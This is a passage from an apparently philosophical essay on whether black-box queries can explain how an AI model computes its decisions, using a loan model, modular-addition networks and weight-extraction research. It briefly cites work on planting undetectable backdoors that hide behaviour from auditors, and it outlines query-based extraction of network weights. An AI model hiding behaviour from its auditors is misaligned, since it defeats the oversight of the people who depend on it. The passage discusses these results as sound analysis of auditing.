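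Cummins's example is a pair of multiplying machines. One uses the school method of multiplying digit by digit and adding the partial products. The other uses repeated addition, so 24 × N takes it about twice as long as 12 × N. The first machine takes about the same time for both, because 12 and 24 have the same number of digits. The machines give identical products, but an observer could tell them apart by timing them. A third machine could use a different method and delay its answers to imitate repeated addition. He thinks it would be hard, though not necessarily impossible, to detect this imitation from the machine's behaviour. For example, the imitation would fail for very large numbers if working out the delays took longer and longer as the numbers grew.

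The problem is especially acute for neural networks. Cummins observes that people can train a network on examples to perform a task they don't know how to do themselves, and may still have little idea afterwards how the network does it.

### Why the balloon popped and why gases expand

Siegel and Craver think much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of explanation. An *etiological explanation* explains something by the causes that came before it, and a *constitutive explanation* explains what a system does by the organised activity of its parts. For example, the kidney's ability to regulate how concentrated the blood is can be explained etiologically, by how kidneys evolved or how they develop in an embryo, or constitutively, by how the kidney's filters and tubes work together.

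The main example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure p, volume V, temperature T and amount n, with R a constant. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. If the pressure stays roughly the same, raising the temperature from 300 to 330 kelvin increases the volume by 10%. Suppose the rubber can stretch to hold only 5% more. The law and the hair dryer then explain why the balloon popped, and they also imply that it would have survived if Anna had stopped at 310 kelvin.

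But the same law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes the expansion more precisely. The explanation has to mention the molecules, which move faster in a hotter gas and hit the walls harder.

Similarly, the lender's statement to Sara that another 4,000 in income would have meant approval identifies something that made a difference to her refusal, so it can serve in an etiological explanation of that refusal. But if Sara asks how the model maps applicants to decisions, the statement only describes a small part of the mapping she wants explained. More counterfactuals would describe more of the mapping, and the complete input-output function would describe all of it exactly, but still wouldn't explain it.

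Cummins would probably not accept that the law explains the single case, since he denies that citing the McGurk effect explains what one person heard. Siegel and Craver have the stronger argument in Sara's case. Her income is distinct from her refusal, and changing her income would have changed the result, whereas a dormitive virtue is just another name for the power to cause sleep.

The philosopher Stuart Glennan suggested to them that the distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation might depend on whether we are explaining a single event, such as the popping, or a regularity, such as the expansion of heated gases. They prefer to distinguish kinds of explanation because a regularity can have both. For example, the lender's model regularly approves totals of 84,000 or more. The etiological explanation is how the training data and procedure led the model to do this, and the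 constitutive explanation is how its internal steps produce the approvals, but queries alone supply neither.

### The argument in steps

Applied to black-box methods, the mechanists' case looks like this:

1. Someone who asks how the lender's model maps applicants to decisions wants a constitutive explanation.
2. A constitutive explanation must give some information about the parts or steps that produce the behaviour.
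3. Counterfactual explanations, attribution scores computed from queries, and the complete input-output function describe only how outputs depend on inputs.
4. A description of how outputs depend on inputs gives no information about the parts or steps in between.
5. Therefore, none of these explains how the model maps applicants to decisions.

Premise 1 is true of how-questions that ask for internal steps or parts, which is the sense used here. Some people who ask "how" want to know something else, and the conclusion doesn't apply to their questions. A bank teller who asks how the model decides may only want to know the rule, and a regulator may want to know how the model was trained.

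Premise 3 follows from how these methods work. It leaves out methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which use a network's activations and weights. It also leaves out anything an outsider might record besides inputs and outputs, such as how long the model takes to answer.

Premise 4 is too strong. If changing Sara's savings changes the output, then some causal path inside the computer must lead from the savings field to the output. The query therefore rules out any mechanism that never reads that field. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the general point that a system's behaviour limits the possible mechanisms for it. Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about how the mind is organised by measuring how long people take over mental tasks and whether one task interferes with another.

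This is also a problem for premise 2, which requires only *some* information about parts or steps. Saying that a path exists from savings to output arguably provides some. A mechanist could reply that every true claim about dependence implies such a path, so mentioning it adds nothing to the description of the behaviour. Premise 2 should then require information about what lies along the path, and premise 4 should state only that input-output facts do not themselves supply this information. If premise 2 is true, the revised argument is sound, and a list of input-output facts is not itself an explanation of how the model works. The argument leaves open whether the list could be good evidence for one.

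### Woodward and Rescorla on explaining without mechanisms

Many philosophers disagree with the mechanists about premise 2. Woodward, whose theory explains events by what would have happened under interventions, defends less mechanistic explanations in *Explanation in Neurobiology* (circulated in 2014, published in 2017). One of his examples, quoted by Siegel and Craver, is a type of network model that represents how people retrieve a memory from a partial cue, as when a few notes bring back a whole song. Such models omit most of the detail of real nerve cells. For Woodward, their value depends on "whether they accurately capture the dependency relations in real neural structures". He agrees that some models describe without explaining, but he thinks his own theory already shows what is wrong with them, just as it shows why barometer readings don't explain storms. He therefore sees no need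 to require that every explanation be mechanistic.

In a 2018 paper, Michael Rescorla defends a similar view of psychology. He draws on theories in which the visual system combines the light reaching the eye with prior expectations about the world. People tend to expect light to come from above, for example, which affects whether they see a shaded patch as a bump or a dent. When experimenters used training to shift this expectation, people's perceptions changed too. Rescorla concludes that the expectation helps to explain what people see, whether or not anyone knows how the brain stores it.

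He also doubts that more detail always improves an explanation. For example, a bridge might collapse under any weight above 5,000 kg. If it collapses under 8,356 kg, giving the exact weight explains the collapse no better than saying the load was over 5,000 kg. He does count some facts about the brain as explanatory, such as that stimulating certain cells changes how fast an object seems to move.

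Rescorla thinks that mechanists must reject good explanations, including the gas law. Siegel and Craver reply that he and Woodward have misread the mechanists. On their account, mechanists such as Craver and Kaplan require an explanation to describe either a relevant earlier cause or a relevant feature of the underlying mechanism, and they accept Woodward's theory of what makes a cause relevant. A person's expectation about light can therefore explain, as an earlier cause, why she sees a bump. It does not explain why her visual system combines expectations with evidence roughly as probability theory recommends, and neuroscientists are looking for the answer in the brain. One review that Siegel and Craver cite suggests that long-term expectations become encoded in how cells in the sensory cortex respond.

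This is a good answer on behalf of Craver and Kaplan, but Wesley Salmon, who inspired much of the mechanist tradition, did hold the view the critics attack. He denied that the gas law was explanatory. Rescorla also found a passage in which Craver calls phenomenal models "at best shallow explanations", where he seems to concede that they explain something.

However, both critics' main examples depend partly on what is inside the system. A person's expectation about light is a state inside her, and Woodward's network is meant to reflect how a real memory system is organised. The nearest equivalent in the first loan program would be the stored sum, which a query does not reveal. So even if Woodward and Rescorla are right about psychology, a list of inputs and outputs may not explain how the lender's model works.

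Woodward has suggested to Siegel and Craver that facts about a mechanism are conditions that must hold for a generalisation about inputs and outputs to be true. Siegel and Craver agree, but point out that many such conditions are not part of the mechanism. For example, the lender's rule holds only while the computer has electricity, but the power supply is not a step between Sara's figures and the lender's refusal.

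Mechanists also have difficulty distinguishing the steps from everything else. Siegel and Craver admit that philosophers still disagree about what makes a part relevant to what the whole does. If removing a region of the brain destroys someone's memory, the region may have stored memories, or the operation may have caused swelling in the area next to it.

### Explaining by the function computed

Other philosophers think that naming the function a system computes can explain its capacity even if we know nothing about its parts. Frances Egan calls this *function-theoretic explanation*. One of her examples is a theory that people reach for objects by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the target in the nervous system. If the hand is at (2, 5) and the target is at (10, 9), the required movement is (8, 4). We already understand subtraction, so we can see why a system that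 computes this function would reach its target, whatever the system is made of.

This view has some force in the lender's case. "The model adds income and savings" is more illuminating than a table of a million decisions, because anyone who understands addition can see that extra income can make up for missing savings. Siegel and Craver allow for this, since they say that *some* redescriptions have explanatory content. But "adds" here names a function rather than the steps the model takes, so it applies equally to the program that subtracts.

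Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that explanation in computational neuroscience is often distinct from mechanistic explanation. She discusses operations that appear in many parts of nervous systems, such as normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to a group of cells. With a constant of 10 and two cells receiving inputs of 10 and 30, the responses are 10/50 = 0.2 and 30/50 = 0.6. Doubling both inputs raises the responses only slightly, to 20/90 ≈ 0.22 and 60/90 ≈ 0.67, and the second remains three times the first.

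Different biological circuits can perform normalisation, so Chirimuuta thinks the details of any one circuit do little to explain why the operation is so common. A better explanation is that normalisation helps nervous systems encode information efficiently. This is a real explanation that doesn't list parts, but it explains why a system would benefit from computing this function. To give such an explanation, an investigator needs to know about the system's surroundings and limitations. Neuroscientists also discovered normalisation largely by recording from individual cells, which an auditor with only black-box access cannot do.

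Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, makes a related objection to Kaplan and Craver. She analyses a mathematical model that explains why nerve cells with different molecular make-up behave alike, and argues that the mechanist framework cannot accommodate it. The two loan programs are a small example of the same kind. They always agree because income + savings ≥ 84,000 exactly when savings ≥ 84,000 − income. This algebra explains the agreement by showing that the difference in their steps doesn't affect the result, but to use it we already have to know what steps each program takes. Someone who had only seen matching outputs would know that the programs agreed on the cases tested, but not why.

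These examples weaken premise 2 as a claim about explanation in general, but they don't show that naming a function is enough to identify the steps that compute it.

### A main route and a backup

Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that the word "cause" covers two relations between events, a distinction that offers another way to see what queries leave out. An event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other, and it *produces* another if it helps bring it about.

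An event can depend on something that did not help to produce it. In one of Hall's examples, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy flies alongside to protect her. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's action, because without it Suzy would never have reached the target. But he did not help to produce the explosion, and may have been miles away from it.

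Production without dependence matters more for black-box methods. Suppose the lender runs both programs on one system. The program that adds is the main route, and the program that subtracts is a backup that takes over if the main one fails to finish. When Sara applies, the main program works normally and rejects her application.

| Income and savings | Main route | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 and 20,000 | The sum is 80,000: refused | The remainder is 24,000, more than her savings: refused |
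| 64,000 and 20,000 | The sum is 84,000: approved | The remainder is 20,000, equal to her savings: approved |
| 60,000 and 24,000 | The sum is 84,000: approved | The remainder is 24,000, equal to her savings: approved |

The main route produced Sara's refusal, but the refusal did not depend on it, because the backup would have produced a refusal too. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*. Many take them to show, as Hitchcock (2007) notes, that one event can cause another without the second depending on the first.

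An auditor who changes Sara's income sees the same results whichever program ran. The auditor's finding that another 4,000 would have brought approval is true in either case, and so is her complete rule, but she can't learn from either which program produced the refusal. A delay might reveal that the backup ran, but not if the lender holds all its decisions until the next morning. Sara has no reason to care about the difference when she plans her next application, but the engineer who has to decide which program to repair does.

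Woodward's approach can handle preemption. If we switched off the backup and then stopped the main route, Sara would get no decision, so her refusal depends on the main route when the backup is off. But this test requires control over both routes, and the auditor controls only the income and savings fields.

Some mechanists would like to define causes without such tests. In *Mechanistic explanation at the limit*, Waskan (2011) warns that if mechanists borrow Woodward's theory, mechanistic explanation may become a mere subset of his kind. Waskan prefers to base causal claims on what actually happens in a mechanism. In *Mechanisms revisited* (2011), Woodward replies that such accounts cannot replace facts about what would make a difference, though he thinks adding information about where and when things happen can capture some of their appeal. Either account can support the claim that the main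 route operated in Sara's refusal, but neither gives the auditor a way to find this out from the decisions.

### Disagreements about the word and about the evidence

A mechanist and a follower of Woodward who have both read the code of the lender's two programs would agree on every decision, every intermediate value, and what would happen if one of those values stuck at zero. They may still disagree about whether the rule "approve totals of 84,000 or more" *explains* how the model decides. Woodward's follower might call the rule a shallow explanation, to use Craver's phrase, while the mechanist might call it "mere redescription". No experiment could settle this, because they already agree about what the rule includes and leaves out.

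Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, proposes to avoid such disputes by using a separate term for each kind of explanation. "Diagnostic" explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, "explication" explanations make its outputs understandable, and "expectation" explanations give stable generalisations about its behaviour. "Role" explanations justify using a model by placing it in its social context. Yao sorts them by what someone could change as a result. For example, Sara could change her savings, and a developer could change a faulty step in the program. With these labels, a lender could offer Sara a good explication without implying that it was also a diagnosis.

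Some disagreements remain even after people define their terms. Chirimuuta claims that efficiency explains why normalisation is so widespread, and whether that is true depends on facts about nervous systems. Hall and his opponents disagree about what causation is, and relabelling explanations would not settle whether production is anything more than a complicated pattern of dependence.

For an auditor, the most pressing disagreement is about evidence. Hodgkin and Huxley believed that their electrical measurements could not single out one mechanism for the membrane, while Cummins shows how timing can distinguish two machines that give identical answers. They could both be right, because how much an outsider can learn depends on what she can measure and which mechanisms she has reason to consider. If the auditor already knew that the lender used one of two programs, and that one was noticeably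 slower for certain applicants, she might be able to identify the program by timing a few well-chosen queries. She could learn much less if she had only a list of decisions and no idea what the candidate programs were.

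## How far input-output behaviour determines the internal computation

An auditor who wants to infer the lender's program from its decisions faces two problems. Her queries reveal only part of the model's input-output function, and even the whole function would not tell her which steps compute it, because different programs can compute the same function. More queries help with the first problem but not the second. Prior knowledge of the model can help with both.

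### From some queries to the whole function

Suppose the lender's form accepts any whole number from 0 to 200,000 for income and for savings. That makes about 40 billion pairs, and an auditor who sent 1,000 queries a second would need about 15 months to try them all. If the form also asked for an age between 18 and 99, she would need about 104 years. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶. Nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

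The inputs an auditor leaves untested matter because many functions agree on the rest. Suppose a model approves or refuses applications based on ten yes-or-no questions, which allow 1,024 different inputs. After the auditor has tested 1,000 of them, the model could still approve or refuse each of the other 24, so about 17 million functions fit everything she has seen.

She needs far fewer queries if she assumes that more income or savings never turns an approval into a refusal. She starts with an income of 200,000 and no savings, lowers the income by one after each approval, and raises the savings by one after each refusal. For the lender's rule, this traces the whole boundary between approval and refusal in about 284,000 queries, which takes under five minutes at the same speed. But the queries do not establish the assumption, because a model that also refused anyone with an income of exactly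 131,313 and savings of exactly 7,000 would give the same answers along her route.

Without that assumption, random queries support a weaker conclusion. If a proposed rule matches the model on 3,000 pairs drawn at random, she can be about 95% confident that it is wrong for fewer than one pair in a thousand. One in a thousand is still 40 million pairs, and a dishonest developer could hide unwanted behaviour among them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of querying will detect.

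Models can also differ on untested inputs without anyone intending it. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes changes to a network's parameters that barely affect its outputs on the inputs it receives in practice but change them substantially on other inputs. An auditor with only a file of past applications could not tell two such networks apart.

### Three programs for one rule

Suppose the auditor knows the lender's decision for every pair of income and savings. She still has to determine whether the lender uses the program that adds, the program that subtracts, or another that gives the same decisions. One such program uses a table that stores an approval or refusal for each of the 40 billion pairs, which takes about five gigabytes. To decide an application, it multiplies the income by 200,001, adds the savings and reads the entry with that number.

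| Program | What it works out for Sara | What the lender must change to raise the threshold to 85,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Add and compare | The sum, 80,000 | One number |
| Subtract and compare | The remainder, 24,000 | One number |
| Look up a table | The entry number, 12,000,080,000 | About 84.5 million entries |

Any calculation that uses only a model's outputs must give the same result for all three programs, provided that it uses the same random samples. An auditor who can only query the programs would therefore find the same counterfactual explanations and attribution scores for each, and a better search or scoring method would not distinguish them.

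The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two programs *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function, and *strongly equivalent* if they also compute it by the same steps, built from the same basic operations. The lender's three programs are only weakly equivalent. Pylyshyn was interested in programs that simulate human thinking, for which weak equivalence is not enough.

Machines with memory can also differ internally in ways their outputs don't reveal. In a 1956 paper, Edward Moore examined what an experimenter can learn about a machine with a finite number of internal states by feeding it a sequence of inputs and recording the outputs. Each input can move the machine from one state to another. Moore showed that some machines have different internal states but produce the same outputs in every such experiment.

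For example, suppose the lender sends every second application to a human reviewer. One counter might do this by alternating between two states, "odd" and "even". Another might cycle through four states and send the application to the reviewer at the second and fourth. Both counters select the same applications, however many the auditor submits. The outputs determine the smallest machine that could produce them, which here has two states, but the lender may be using the larger one.

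### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block uses a giant lookup table to argue that behaviour does not determine whether something is intelligent. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A natural proposal is that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type.

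Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour with one side always replying sensibly. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and an hour allows only so much typing. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It replies sensibly to everything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

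Block describes a behavioural disposition, to a first approximation, as a possibly infinite set of statements of the form "if this input occurs, that output follows". A complete list of counterfactuals about the lender's model would be such a set. If Block is right, even such a list for a conversation partner would leave out something we want to know about that partner.

Block claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour rule out intelligence, not that a system must be built like us to think. If we met Martians who behaved as we do but processed information differently, he says, it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. Critics may object that every machine has a programmer. Block answers that a machine's replies would be its own if its programmers had given it general methods for learning and solving problems.

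*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that his lookup-table machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. This dispute matters little for questions about a model's steps, because the example only needs to show that a table and a thinking person could give the same replies by different means.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too large. If a conversation has only 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of words. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ were sensible, the table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, but an investigator who knows roughly how much memory a system has can use the table's size to rule out a full table. The same reasoning would exclude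 the lender's five-gigabyte table if the whole system ran on a chip with one megabyte of memory, but it would not help her tell whether the system adds or subtracts.

### Clocks and pizzas

People wrote the lender's programs and imagined Block's machine, but trained networks can also learn different procedures for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found this for a very simple task. Small networks were trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12 instead of 59, so 8 + 6 = 2. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so anyone can check the whole function in seconds, and only the second gap remains.

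Their networks were transformers, which contain a component called attention that controls how information from different parts of the input combines. In one network attention worked normally, and in the other Zhong and colleagues held it constant. Both networks learned to represent each number t as a point on a circle,

(cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/59,

where the whole number k determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie. They then used the points differently.

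The network with normal attention followed a procedure that Nanda and co-workers had discovered earlier, known as the *clock*. It adds the angles of the two points a and b, using the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

It then gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, of cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

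The other network used the *pizza* procedure. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, much as one might identify a cut through a pizza. It does this by roughly doubling the midpoint's angle, and its score for c is approximately

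|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

On an ordinary clock face, 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°. The clock procedure adds these angles to get 240°, which is 8 o'clock. The pizza procedure doubles the angle of their midpoint, 120°, and also gets 240°. For 10 + 10, the midpoint is at 300°, on the other half of the same line through the centre, and doubling gives 600°, which is also 8 o'clock.

The clock procedure has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which a network can easily compute with ordinary units that replace negative numbers with zero, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

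### What the confidences reveal

Both networks always give the right answer, so their answers cannot tell them apart. But the pizza score contains an extra factor that depends on the difference between the two inputs. Here are the scores that the formulas give to the correct answer, 8, on a 12-hour clock face with k = 1:

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
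| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, and all the possible answers score zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network handles these pairs by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

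The test for the extra factor takes the scores for correct answers and divides their typical spread among input pairs with the same difference by their spread among all pairs. If the scores depended only on the difference, the ratio would be 0. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. An outsider can calculate this ratio without looking inside the network, but only if they receive the scores as well as the answers. Whether the two networks have the same input-output function therefore depends on whether the output is taken to be the answers or the scores.

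The scores alone don't identify a particular circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor appears in a family of calculations that treat the two inputs alike, and they define the pizza procedure by this pattern rather than by one circuit. The circuit they found in their network was more complicated than their simplest example. They also needed access to the network's internals for some of their best evidence. After they reduced the pizza network to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

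Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs would also have to think of the right candidate procedures. About 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained represented numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these models' procedures for later study.

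### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is in both lists.

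A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues find that networks approximate this kind of division. Each unit is active for a group of numbers that lie close together when we count round the circle in steps of a certain size. The correct answer belongs to the groups that several such units pick out, and combining more units with different step sizes tends to rule out wrong answers. The number of step sizes needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They report that this account fits all the transformers and simpler networks they trained, which had one to four layers.

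They compare the two procedures for carrying out the abstract algorithm to different programs for a standard graph search. One program may use a queue and another a linked list, but both visit the neighbours of a point before moving further out. Zhong and colleagues' distinction still holds, since the two procedures multiply or average at different points and produce different scores. But whether the networks compute the answer in the same way depends on how much detail counts. Similarly, we could describe the lender's adding and subtracting programs as two ways of comparing an applicant's resources with a threshold, whereas the table makes no such comparison at any level of detail.

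If all networks trained on a task used the same abstract algorithm, an outsider could infer it from the task alone. McCracken and colleagues call the idea that networks share an algorithm a testable hypothesis, and their evidence comes from looking inside networks that learned one kind of arithmetic. Researchers had earlier suggested a single algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations, but others then examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different one.

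### Errors and timing

Psychologists cannot observe a person's procedure directly either, so they often study mistakes and response times. A child who says 63 − 27 is 44 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If she also says 52 − 38 is 26, a random slip is unlikely.

An auditor could look for similar mistakes in the lender's programs. Suppose the computer stores intermediate results the way a car's odometer does, with five digits and no minus sign, so 100,000 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 99,999.

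| Income and savings | Add and compare | Subtract and compare |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 and 20,000 | Stores 80,000: refused | Stores 24,000: refused |
| 70,000 and 40,000 | Stores 110,000 as 10,000: wrongly refused | Stores 14,000: approved |
| 90,000 and 5,000 | Stores 95,000: approved | Stores −6,000 as 94,000: wrongly refused |

Two queries now distinguish the programs, but only because the programs no longer compute exactly the same function. Errors are valuable evidence because two procedures that agree when both work correctly often fail on different inputs. However, an auditor who already knows the complete function, including its errors, learns nothing more from them.

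Response times provide information about the computation that the input-output function leaves out. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit added roughly 40 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. He inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones one at a time, and that they continue to the end even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, each extra digit would delay "yes" answers less than "no" answers, because "yes" answers would require fewer comparisons on average.

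Other psychologists, including James Townsend, pointed out that a process that makes all the comparisons at once can produce the same times if it works more slowly as the list grows. Inferences from timing therefore depend on assumptions about which basic operations the mind has and how long they take. Pylyshyn thought that psychologists had to specify these operations before they could say whether a program was strongly equivalent to a person. An engineer could look up the basic operations of the lender's computer, but the auditor would still learn little from timing, because adding and subtracting two numbers usually take the same time.

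### Recovering a network's weights

Strong evidence also shows that behaviour can reveal a great deal about a system's insides. Under certain assumptions, investigators can recover a neural network's weights from queries alone. The methods work mainly for networks built from *ReLU* units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

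Suppose the lender's system has a single ReLU unit and returns a score instead of a decision. With income and savings in thousands, the score is

f = 2 · max(0, income + savings − 84).

The function is flat on one side of the line where income and savings total 84, and slopes upwards on the other. An auditor can find the bend by making three evenly spaced queries, adding the outer two scores and subtracting twice the middle one. Around an income of 70 and savings of 20, this gives 14 + 10 − 2 · 12 = 0, so the function is straight there. Around an income of 64 with the same savings, it gives 2 + 0 − 2 · 0 = 2, so there is a bend.

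She can use a second point on the bend, such as an income of 60 and savings of 24, to work out that the bend follows the line income + savings = 84. The unit therefore gives both inputs equal weight, and its constant is −84 times that weight. The slope beyond the bend shows that the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights is 2. But she cannot tell what each weight is, because max(0, 2 · income + 2 · savings − 168) with an outgoing weight of 1 gives the same score.

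*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) extends this idea to networks with many layers. Each unit in the first layer creates a straight boundary through the space of inputs. A boundary from a deeper layer bends wherever it crosses one from an earlier layer, so an investigator can tell from the bends which unit comes first, and can work out the weight between the two units from how sharply the boundary bends. Working one layer at a time, the investigator can recover everything except the order of the units within each layer and the scale of their weights, neither of which affects the outputs.

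Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, made the method far more precise. They recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in under an hour with about three million queries. No recovered weight was off by more than about 1.4 billionths. The inputs were 784-pixel images, so the queries covered a minute fraction of the possible inputs. So few were enough because the researchers knew what kind of function they were looking for. They assumed that they knew the network's architecture, could submit any input and received the full numerical output at high precision.

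Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions:

- *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents an attack that needs only labels, such as "approve" and "refuse". In theory it recovers the network's score up to a constant factor, which labels cannot reveal, because doubling a score never moves it from one side of zero to the other.
- Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered the number and size of the layers as well as the weights. They succeeded with every network they tested, but these were all small ReLU networks in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. One with about 55,000 parameters took 44 minutes with the faster of their two methods.

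According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Fefferman proved in 1994 that two networks with smooth sigmoid units and the same input-output function are identical up to trivial changes. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that such results for smooth units depend on certain conditions.

The input-output behaviour of a ReLU network does not always determine its weights. Two units that both compute max(0, age − 40) and feed into the output with weights of 3 and −3 cancel exactly, so no query can reveal them. Rolnick and Körding describe a less contrived case. If a unit in the second layer is never active when a certain unit in the first layer is, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect on any output. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every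 architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of possible weights that can be determined from the function. They do not show that trained networks usually fall in this region. They also construct networks whose weights can vary in some ways without changing the function, even though removing any unit would change it.

### What the weights leave open

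These results do not conflict with the example of the three programs, because the methods assume that the system is a network that takes weighted sums and replaces negative ones with zero. This assumption already settles much of how the system works, and the queries are needed only to find the numbers. Suppose the lender's system instead subtracts the income from 84, subtracts the result from the savings and doubles whatever is left above zero. It gives the same scores as the single ReLU unit, so the auditor would recover the same weights and conclude that the system adds income and savings. Her description would predict the scores correctly but would be wrong about the steps the system uses to compute them.

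When the assumption is true, she can run the recovered copy and read its activations, which match the original's apart from order and scale. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reaches a related result that does not require full recovery of the weights. Under certain assumptions, models that behave the same way have last-layer activations that differ only by a reversible linear transformation and a shift. A feature that can be read from one model's last layer with a linear formula should then be readable from the other's too, though this does not show how either model computed it.

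Even a perfect copy of a network does not by itself explain the network's algorithm. Anyone can see from the single unit's weights that it adds two figures and compares the sum with 84. Larger networks are harder to interpret. Zhong and colleagues had every weight of their networks from the start, and the task was simple clock arithmetic, but they still had to work out that one network averaged points on a circle rather than adding angles. They then had to test that idea against the network's scores and activations. An auditor who recovered 100,000 weights from a digit recogniser would, like its developers, still not know what most of them do. She could begin to find out by changing the copy's activations and watching the output, but researchers who do this can arrive at more than one explanation of the same network.

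## What changing a model's internal states adds

An auditor who has a model's weights can change a value in the middle of a computation and see how the output changes. This is still counterfactual reasoning, but about a variable inside the model. If such experiments can reveal a mechanism, black-box methods are limited because they change only the model's inputs, not because they rely on counterfactuals.

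### Mechanisms as counterfactuals about parts

In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) argues that counterfactuals can describe a mechanism itself. Each part of a mechanism follows a generalisation that still holds under some interventions. The parts are also *modular*, which means that one can in principle change how one part behaves without changing how the others do.

His first example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls it down and friction resists, so its acceleration is

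a = g sin φ − μg cos φ

where g is the strength of gravity, φ is the angle of the slope and μ measures how rough the surfaces are. With a slope of 30° and μ = 0.3, the block accelerates at about 2.35 metres per second squared. Greasing the slope might lower μ to 0.1 and raise the acceleration to about 4.05, but it would leave the pull of gravity as it was. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the acceleration would be only 0.38, but friction would still be μ times the force pressing the block against the slope. Since we can change either relationship without disturbing the other, we can work out what the block would do after any combination of such changes.

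A second example shows what this adds to changing inputs. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes when lactose is present. Lactose might switch on the genes for these enzymes directly. Alternatively, a repressor protein might keep the genes off until a substance formed from lactose disables it, as the biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod proposed. Adding and removing lactose alone would give the same results either way. But bacteria with a mutation that prevents them from making the repressor produce the enzymes with or without lactose. Jacob and Monod's model predicts this, whereas the direct model predicts that these bacteria would still need lactose.

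The lender's adding program is modular in this sense. If we raise the threshold to 85,000, the program still calculates 80,000 for Sara. If we make the first step ignore her savings, the second step still compares whatever it receives with 84,000.

Woodward presents modularity as a necessary condition for a good model of a mechanism. He doubts that psychologists' box diagrams usually meet it, because researchers rarely show that they could change one box without changing the others. In a later paper, *Mechanistic Explanation*, he agrees with the philosopher John Dupré that many biological systems probably need less machine-like explanations. The same doubt applies to trained networks, since nobody designed their parts to be separate.

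### Copying a value from one run to another

*Activation patching* is a common way to change a network's internal states. Researchers also call it an *interchange intervention*, especially when they use it to test what an internal value represents. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on one input, the source, and record an internal value.
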